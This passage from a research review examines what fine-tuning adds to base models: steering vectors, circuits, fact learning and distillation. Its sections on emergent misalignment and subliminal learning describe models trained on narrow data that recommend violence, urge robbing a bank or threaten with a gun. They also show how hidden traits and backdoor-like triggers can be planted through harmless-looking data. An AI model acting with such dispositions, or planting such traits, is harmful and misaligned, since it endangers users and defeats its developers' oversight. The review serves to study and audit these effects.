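The researchers first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into between 5 and 15 categories, based on that model's activations. The categories are meant to capture operations such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. They then ran the base model over the same solutions and noted where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each category, they trained a vector that made the reasoning model's choice more probable when added to the base model's activations about a third of the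 way through its layers. A small extra network set the strength of the vector.

The researchers tested the vectors by having the base model solve new problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. When the two models predicted different next tokens, a program used the reasoning model's activations to pick a category and added that category's vector. Otherwise, the base model continued unaided. The table gives results on MATH500 for pairs of matching size, plus QwQ-32B, whose developers used both kinds of training.

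| Reasoning model | Later training | Base | Base, steered | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 4.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | A teacher's solutions | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% | 12.0% |
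| R1-Distill 32B | A teacher's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 22.7% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering roughly 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning. Steering recovered about 11% for the other five, which were trained on a teacher's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while training on a teacher's solutions teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that flaws in their steering vectors could also explain the low figure for the second group. The contrast still fits Yue and colleagues' comparison of the same two kinds of training.

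The results depend on which vectors are used. In two of the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, choosing categories at random recovered 20% to 28%, and random vectors made the base model worse. But the experiment doesn't show that the base model could do the rest by itself, because much of the help came from the reasoning model.

The vectors are themselves a small adaptation. For the base model with 1.5 billion weights, each vector has 1,536 numbers, so 15 vectors would have about 23,000. That is many more than the 13 that were enough in TinyLoRA. The team trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's choices, so the vectors could contain something the base model lacked.

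The program also uses the reasoning model while the base model is generating a solution. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and the program steers 30 of them, choosing among 15 categories each time. The choice of places and categories could convey up to about 280 bits, far more than it takes to specify a numerical answer. Fixed vectors are unlikely to spell out answers, but the program steers exactly where the reasoning model would have written something else. Those may often be the places where the base model is about to make a mistake, so some of the recovered score may come from the reasoning model's mathematical ability. A stricter test would use only the base model's activations to decide when to steer.

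*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction computed from a base model's own activations. Adding this direction to the activations of a reasoning model finetuned from that base model made the reasoning model backtrack, meaning that it abandoned a line of thought and tried another. The direction worked about as well as one computed from the reasoning model, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. The direction was already present after pretraining, but the model only learned to respond to it by backtracking during later training.

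### Has anyone seen a new mechanism form?

All the attention heads in an adapted model were already in the base model, so a new mechanism has to consist of existing components performing a new function. A convincing example of one would need components that do not perform that function in the base model, even with a suitable prompt or steering. Disabling them in the adapted model should remove the new ability and leave most others intact. They should also begin performing the function when the ability appears during training, and do so again when the training is repeated.

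Few studies can meet the last condition because, as *Position* (2026) points out, most examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. The paper's main counterexample is research on induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model learn from its prompt. Researchers tracked these heads through training and saw them form as the model got better at learning from its prompt.

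Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, make the most direct claim that new mechanisms form in later training. They mapped circuits every 100 steps and looked for attention heads in the adapted model's circuit that were absent from the original's. Supervised fine-tuning of a small Qwen mathematics model added many such heads. About half appeared in the first 100 steps, and most remained. Reinforcement learning on the same model added only a few, which appeared and disappeared as the rewards rose and fell. Reinforcement learning added many more to a Llama model that was weaker at mathematics, which may mean that weaker starting models need more new heads.

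Disabling these heads gave mixed results. In a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model trained on R1's solutions, disabling them lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem, and the score on another competition from 66.2% to 59.0%. In the 7-billion-weight version, it raised the AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%. In the Qwen model after supervised fine-tuning, disabling about ten of the new heads brought scores close to zero. But disabling heads that the smaller DeepSeek model uses for trivia questions also brought its mathematics scores to zero, so a collapse shows that the disabled heads are necessary, but not that they are specific to mathematics.

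Park and colleagues' method for finding the heads is a further reason for doubt. They compared typical openings of a reasoning model's answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the original model's more formal openings. Some of the heads may respond to this difference in style and have little to do with mathematics.

An importance cut-off can also make an old component look new. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) describes fine-tuning as forming a new circuit, mostly by adding and removing connections in the middle layers. It counts only the top 5% of connections by importance, so an existing connection that rises just above that cut-off looks like an addition. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem with methods that compare lists of features from two models. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature,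 and current methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

Small adapters are easier to examine because researchers know exactly where the changes are. In the rank-1 adapter that Ward and colleagues trained for reasoning, one part responded consistently to the word "Wait", and many others responded to mathematical symbols or the language of reasoning. But the team could not show that these parts cause the reasoning. Steering the model with them had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal strength, and the model then mostly backtracked.

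Sato and colleagues found some evidence against simple reuse. They took adapters trained on school mathematics and kept only the part of their output along the directions in which the original model's activations vary most. Most of the benefit disappeared, but keeping the adapters' own directions preserved nearly all of it. The adapters therefore did more than amplify the model's dominant signals. They may have added new signals, or strengthened ones that the original model had but seldom used.

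## Why can a narrow dataset change behaviour far outside its subject?

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security holes and then asked it about other subjects. Some of its answers recommended violence to make money, and others argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. One explanation is that a model learns to write as many kinds of character during pretraining, so a small dataset can select a disposition as well as a skill.

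### Selecting a character

Web text has many kinds of writers, from patient teachers to con artists, and a language model predicts a passage better if it can infer what sort of person wrote it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. *Story Imprinting* (2026) uses the name "persona selection model" for the account that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many humans, fictional characters and AIs, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

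A hypothetical example shows how little data the selection could take. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to the author of some code being a careful programmer and 1% to the author being a malicious one. The careful programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and the malicious one in half. After one program with a hole, the probability that the author is malicious rises to 34%, and after two it reaches 96%. Training strengthens whatever makes the examples more probable, though it doesn't literally do this calculation. A malicious programmer would also have unpleasant views on people and money, which would show in conversations unrelated to code.

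Two results support parts of this account. In *Story Imprinting*, researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about humans, and the characters' traits still transferred to the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still be used to steer the model after post-training.

### Insecure code and stated intent

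Betley's dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with vulnerable code. The models that gave misaligned answers after this training included GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to a press release from Nature Asia. The most quoted rate of misaligned answers, 20%, comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect.

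Betley and colleagues also changed the apparent intent by giving an educational reason for wanting vulnerable code in the requests. Training on these requests did not make the model broadly misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original requests, so they had learned the same skill. In the invented example, a helpful teacher would also supply vulnerable code on request, so the code would no longer be evidence of malice. This control is some of the best evidence for the persona account.

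But the protection is incomplete. Telling the educational models "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" brought back misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under a system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation) that called the model malicious and evil. The model behaved better on standard tests but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned writing insecure code. So a stated reason may tie the bad disposition to a context without removing it.

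### OpenAI's search for the features involved

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced the effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Versions of GPT-4o that had not been given safety training also became misaligned, so the effect is more than a loss of trained refusals.

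The OpenAI team then used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside the model. This second network breaks activations down into a few active features out of a large set, here 2.1 million. The team trained it on GPT-4o's pretraining data, found the features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, and steered the model with the top 1,000. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other strong features responded to sarcasm.

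Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. The reward gives little information per answer, but this training still caused broad misalignment, so they infer that the disposition is easy to specify and may already be represented in the model. Some of the retrained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

Reversing the change also took little training. The team gave the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code 35 more training steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so its general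 disposition had recovered more than its coding.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such features could still be a by-product of the harmful training. To rule this out, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts its persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning.

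### Weird generalization

If a narrow dataset changes behaviour by selecting a character, it should be able to do so without containing anything harmful. Betley, Cocola and colleagues tested this in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025). They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, naming the telegraph as a major recent invention. Another dataset contained 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but a model trained on them took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

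In a third experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of the first film's Terminator. The training data contained no such behaviour, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned about the films in pretraining. These cases are more convincing than insecure code because the character the model adopts is easy to recognise.

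### Is a general change easier to learn?

Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment confined to one task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various training schedules to find one that would keep the misalignment narrower. No strong run learned the task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

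Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this trade-off in five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained the models on unsafe advice about one subject and compared the rates of unsafe answers on that subject and on others. Once they rescaled the rates to stretch out values near 0% and 100%, the points for each pair of subjects fell close to a single line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved a model along that line, so reducing the spread generally meant teaching less of the target behaviour.

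Training only part of the network did change the line. Between medical and do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. So a narrower solution exists, but ordinary training tends not to produce it. This explanation is compatible with the persona account, since a ready-made character could be what makes the general change easy.

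### Evidence against a complete change of character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of an evil persona is misleading. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the base model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful for prompts closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts.

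Models that were merely instructed to be evil did not behave this way. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with an evil system prompt, though the second figure ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models. Format also mattered, as putting the same content into code instead of advice cut misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

Li and colleagues also found no universal direction for misalignment. Removing a medical-advice model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.3%.

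These results are good evidence against the idea that a single evil character takes over in every conversation, but they still allow for several characters whose influence depends on context. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests something close to this by training a model in a role such as "Competitor" and measuring how far the behaviour stays confined to that role. In one experiment, the researchers first trained the model to respond in the role much as it does by default. When they later trained it in reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring), the behaviour spread much further, and the measure of confinement fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

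*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may instead damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. Some measurements make this a reasonable suspicion. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. The rate was 4.5% after training on scatological answers, and an earlier study had reported 4.0% for malicious code. A small rate of misaligned answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned malice from its data.

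*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes misaligned models whose answers are coherent 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, so damage to the model can't fully explain the misalignment. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it.

### Replications on larger and newer models

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They trained separate copies of each model on secure and insecure code, with two runs for each that differed only in their random seeds. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, were reliably more misaligned after training on insecure code. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, the DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship". The one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a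 gun.

Misalignment usually appeared late, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping early kept at least 90% of the coding skill with no statistically significant misalignment. Stopping early did not work for reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models misaligned before they had learned the task well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues also used advice and found that shorter training didn't help.

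*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of eight open models on 13 datasets. The tests scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on questions outside the subject of the training data. The shift in the table is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5.

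| Model | Average shift | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 |

Size doesn't predict the shift among these models. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and shift, but it came mostly from models above 200 billion weights, larger than any in this table. The two newest models changed least, but Qwen3.8 may be a poor test because most of its layers use a design other than attention, and the adapters reached only part of each of those layers. Ministral lost 6.7 points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its shift may come from damage to the model.

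Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, although it increased discrimination. Emergent misalignment is therefore real, but GPT-4o's 20% rate of misaligned answers is a poor predictor of how insecure code affects other models.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an even less obvious route, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

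Suppose that changing a model's weights in one direction raises the probability of both "cat" and the number 482. If a student with those weights is trained on lists with too many 482s, its weights move in that direction and it comes to favour cats. In a different model, 482 may share a direction with something else.

Cloud and colleagues' theory makes this more exact. Let Δ be a small change to the starting weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J record how much each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. If the student starts from the same weights, one training step of size η towards those outputs changes its weights by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

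Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A small step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. When the trait comes from a system prompt, the teacher's weights don't change. For this case, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar vector.

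Most experiments suggest that it matters whether the teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. When small Pythia models were trained on a teacher's number lists, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model named its preferred animal more often than any untreated control did, typically by 35 percentage points. Among students with different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% did, typically by 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's full token probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, sharing its base model gave no consistent advantage.

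The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues raised a Qwen student's preference for wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the preference was only 12.9% without the system prompt used in training. They saw no transfer when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see transfer in Pythia when training all the weights, so the effect isn't purely a product of LoRA.

### Finding out what a dataset will teach

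Someone reading the number lists would not detect a love of cats. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) therefore sets the task of predicting a dataset's unintended effects before anyone trains on it. Li and colleagues' distance measure is one way to do this, since it needs only the untuned model, the dataset and the test prompts.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, score each example for a particular behaviour. They write the behaviour as a system prompt s, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish, and compute

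score = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p),

where p is the example's prompt and r its response. A positive score means that the instruction makes the response more probable. For datasets that pair a better response with a worse one, they subtract the second response's score from the first's. They then keep only the highest-scoring examples. A model trained on such a selection replied in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish.

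The selection works because many small effects add up. If an instruction makes each of 10,000 responses just 1% more probable, it makes the whole set about 10⁴³ times more probable. No single example would look suspicious, yet adopting the behaviour would help the model predict all of them. Unlike most transfer through numbers, the method works across model families. Shetty's *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* attributes the hidden effects to a fairly simple structure, largely shared across models, in how prompts change their probabilities.

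An auditor could use the same score to check a dataset for a particular behaviour, but would have to know which behaviour to look for, and few people would think to test a list of bird names for nineteenth-century opinions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a method that recovers the hidden trait without a guess, by searching for a prompt that explains the data. Once training has begun, the model's internal features can also help. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment tests had not yet detected a problem.

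## What can a small dataset not supply?

A list of outdated bird names could make a model write like someone in the nineteenth century only because the model had learned about that period in pretraining. A small dataset can't have such an effect when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The clearest examples of such knowledge are facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as the location of an obscure village or the code a medical database assigns to a symptom.

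### Learning new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S base model could already answer them. The model answered each question 170 times, using ten few-shot prompts, and the team called a fact unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on questions about other people and places.

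The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test scores usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when a model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the facts but scored lower on the test. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at its peak and 25.8% after 50 passes. On test questions that the base model had reliably answered, the trained model's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

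A simple formula fits the results for the different mixtures fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose that half the training facts are unknown. Learning only the known half gives 40.6%, and then learning the unknown half lowers the score by about 4.2 points. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

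Gekhman and colleagues think training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered only 56% to 59% of the test questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% however long it trained. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for another cause: a model that has learned a new fact gives the words of that fact's answer more probability even in unrelated contexts.

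The experiment used a single model, and it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't add facts, since the model did learn all 6,142. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) measured how quickly a model learns individual facts. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the codes for 800 terms in a medical vocabulary, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. It counted a fact as latent if the model gave the right code at least once in 50 samples before this training.

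The model knew 2.8% of the codes at the start and had learned 71.9% after 20 passes. It took an average of 2.9 passes to learn a latent fact and 11.4 to learn any other. After the researchers adjusted for how common the terms and codes were, the model was still about 2.6 times as likely to learn a latent fact at any given point in training. Whether a fact was latent was the strongest predictor of learning they found, though the number of diseases linked to a term mattered nearly as much. The model still eventually learned about 70% of the facts that had never appeared in its samples.

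Training seldom helped with codes outside the training set. In a second vocabulary, the model learned 22 of 379 such codes (5.8%), most of which were already latent. Few-shot examples can show a model how to use arithmetic it already knows, but it can't infer an unlearned code from examples of other codes.

### Facts a model can recite but not use

A model may also store a fact in a form that fine-tuning can't bring out. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave details such as birthplace, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had also learned in pretraining.

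| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

Models trained on one biography per person could recite the text almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about it. Using a larger model and up to 1,350 passes through the biographies did not help. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a probe could not identify a person's employer from these models' activations until just before the biography named it. When a model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, a probe could identify the employer as soon as the model had read the person's name. The models trained on single biographies had tied the employer to the preceding sentences, which a question doesn't supply.

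The models did much better when their pretraining mixed the biographies with questions about half of the people, answering 86.6% of questions about the other half even with one biography per person. This is a reason to include questions and answers in pretraining or midtraining, as the Olmo team did. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary models, since the web describes well-known people in many different ways. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people helped the model answer questions about people with only one biography.

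### Imitating a stronger model

In 2023, many developers hoped to reproduce ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. The imitation models' style had become very similar to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, while the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time.

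Models trained to imitate ChatGPT did not do better on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving. On Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA scored 17 before tuning and 10 after training on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations. Some of that drop may have occurred because a chatty style doesn't suit a test of short answers. Training on about 6,000 short questions written to resemble the test raised the score to 22, while ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that an open model could catch up with ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks only with a better base model or an enormous amount of imitation data.

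Developers have since tried the second option for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes students fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions, from the company's reasoning model. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, learned far more than a style, scoring 28.9% on AIME 2024 while GPT-4o scored 9.3%. But on GPQA, which also requires scientific knowledge, the student scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

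Training on the teacher's solutions also helped more than reinforcement learning did. After DeepSeek trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the same base model trained on R1's solutions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a later reinforcement-learning run on that base model that reached 60.4%, so better methods have closed about half the gap.

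A thousand solutions are a poor substitute for 800,000 when the starting model is weak. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen models trained on the s1 team's thousand problems with DeepSeek's students of the same size:

| Weights | MATH, 1,000 examples | MATH, 800,000 examples | AIME, 1,000 examples | AIME, 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 42.6% | 81.8% | 6.7% | 40.0% |
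| 7 billion | 74.0% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| 14 billion | 79.4% | 90.4% | 23.3% | 58.6% |
| 32 billion | 87.0% | 91.4% | 36.7% | 83.3% |

The AIME scores are rough, and the two largest models' scores differ by more than ten points from those their developers reported. DeepSeek's two smaller student models also started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which may explain some of their lead. Still, at 32 billion weights, the model trained on the smaller dataset comes within five points of DeepSeek's on MATH but falls far short on AIME, the harder test.

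### Passing on skills and facts separately

Ordinary tests can't show whether a student model has gained knowledge or learned to use what it had. Tang and Yang (2026) separated the two in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. The knowledge consisted of random tables that turn a pair of digits into another digit, so a model could only memorise them. The skill was doing several lookups in a branching order, like working out two brackets and then combining the results. Each student started out knowing 20 tables and how to use them one after another. Some teachers also knew five more tables, and others knew how to handle branches.

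In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the teacher provides its probabilities for the next token at every step. Students of the branching teachers solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns they had never practised, compared with under 1% for a control group. Students of the teachers with extra tables answered only 13.1% of single lookups in those tables.

Most of this difference came from how training compares the two models' probabilities. If S(w) and T(w) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token w, the usual measure is the reverse divergence,

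Σ S(w) log(S(w)/T(w)),

and the alternative is the forward divergence,

Σ T(w) log(T(w)/S(w)).

The first weights each token by the student's own probability, so training barely raises the probability of a correct answer that starts out very unlikely under the student, much as in reinforcement learning. The second weights tokens by the teacher's probability. Switching to the second raised accuracy on the new tables from 11.0% to 54.1% in a Qwen model and from 33.0% to 94.1% in a Gemma model. The failure to learn the facts was therefore mostly due to the training method.

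The usual method gave a similar but weaker result on real questions. Tang and Yang fine-tuned a teacher on 809 facts from 2026 until it answered 84.6% of those same questions correctly. Its student scored 9.6%, slightly below its starting score of 11.3%. A mathematics teacher that scored 43.8% on new competition problems raised its student from 17.4% to 23.9%, or 13 more problems out of 201. This closed only about a quarter of the initial gap between them.

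Student models can also pick up faults. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes students that copied their teachers' overconfidence, and others that reached a correct answer, rechecked it needlessly and changed it to a wrong one. It also notes that longer reasoning can't recover a fact the model lacks.

### Predicting the tuned model from the base model

Although later training depends heavily on the base model, the base model's scores only partly predict the results. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine mixtures of data, gave them the same fine-tuning, and compared their scores before and after on 20 tests. The average correlation was 0.49 for models with 240 million weights and 0.59 for models with one billion, so even in the larger models the earlier scores accounted for only about a third of the variation in the later ones.

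Tests of science and common sense were the most reliable predictors. Some language tests were useless, and on two of them the smaller models that scored higher before tuning tended to score lower afterwards. Each correlation comes from only nine models, so the correlations for single tests are imprecise. Models of the same size differed only in their pretraining data, so their order is harder to predict than that of models that differ widely in quality.

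Comparisons of stronger models suggest that their rankings change less with later training. *No Second Run* (2026) reports fine-tuning several base models on the same 6.3 billion tokens. The developers' own model ranked second to a Qwen model on general tests both before and after fine-tuning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had a higher one afterward.

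The right test is a better guide to choosing a base model than size. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) scores base models on how well they tell better responses from worse ones. That score correctly predicted that Qwen3-4B would overtake the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B on a test of health advice after reinforcement learning. The check covered only three models.

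### What tuning makes a model lose

Specialised training can also remove knowledge the base model had. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's second vocabulary, the model gave 43 codes correctly before training and got 24 of them wrong at some point during it. These errors were much less common among codes in the training set than among those left out.

The training method affects how much a model's other abilities decline. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the average score on six other tests by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's weights change less when it trains on text similar to what it would write itself.

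Supervised tuning does not always cause such losses, however. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to classify 200,000 financial headlines by the kind of event they describe. The model improved at the task and kept its general scores close to their original level. The team tried many settings and selected the five runs that beat the original model on every test, so the result shows that forgetting can be avoided, but not that it is rare. Most of those runs used a low learning rate, and all of them made only one pass through the data.

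### Continued training on a much larger corpus

Developers can instead continue pretraining to teach a model a large body of knowledge. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) started with a one-billion-weight OLMo-2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 60 billion tokens of selected web pages, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, mathematics and instructions. That is 80,000 times as much text as LIMA's thousand examples.

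Plain text prediction improved factual recall more than distillation from a larger chat model, although distillation was better for reasoning. He et al. attribute this to the facts the student model still has to learn so late in training, which tend to be ones the teacher is uncertain about. They divided factual questions into five groups by how uncertain the teacher was about the answer. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the answers in the group where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the group where it was least certain. A real document states a rare fact directly, while an uncertain teacher spreads its probability over several answers. When the team used the teacher only for tokens the teacher was confident about, the student kept about 97% of the recall from plain prediction and scored at least 1.6 times as high on reasoning.

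The 5% figure also shows that a model can fail to learn rare facts even from a large corpus. Together with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, it suggests that a company adding its own archive to a model should include several versions of each important document, with different wording and order. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small language model to write these versions, since rewriting a document doesn't require prior knowledge of its facts.

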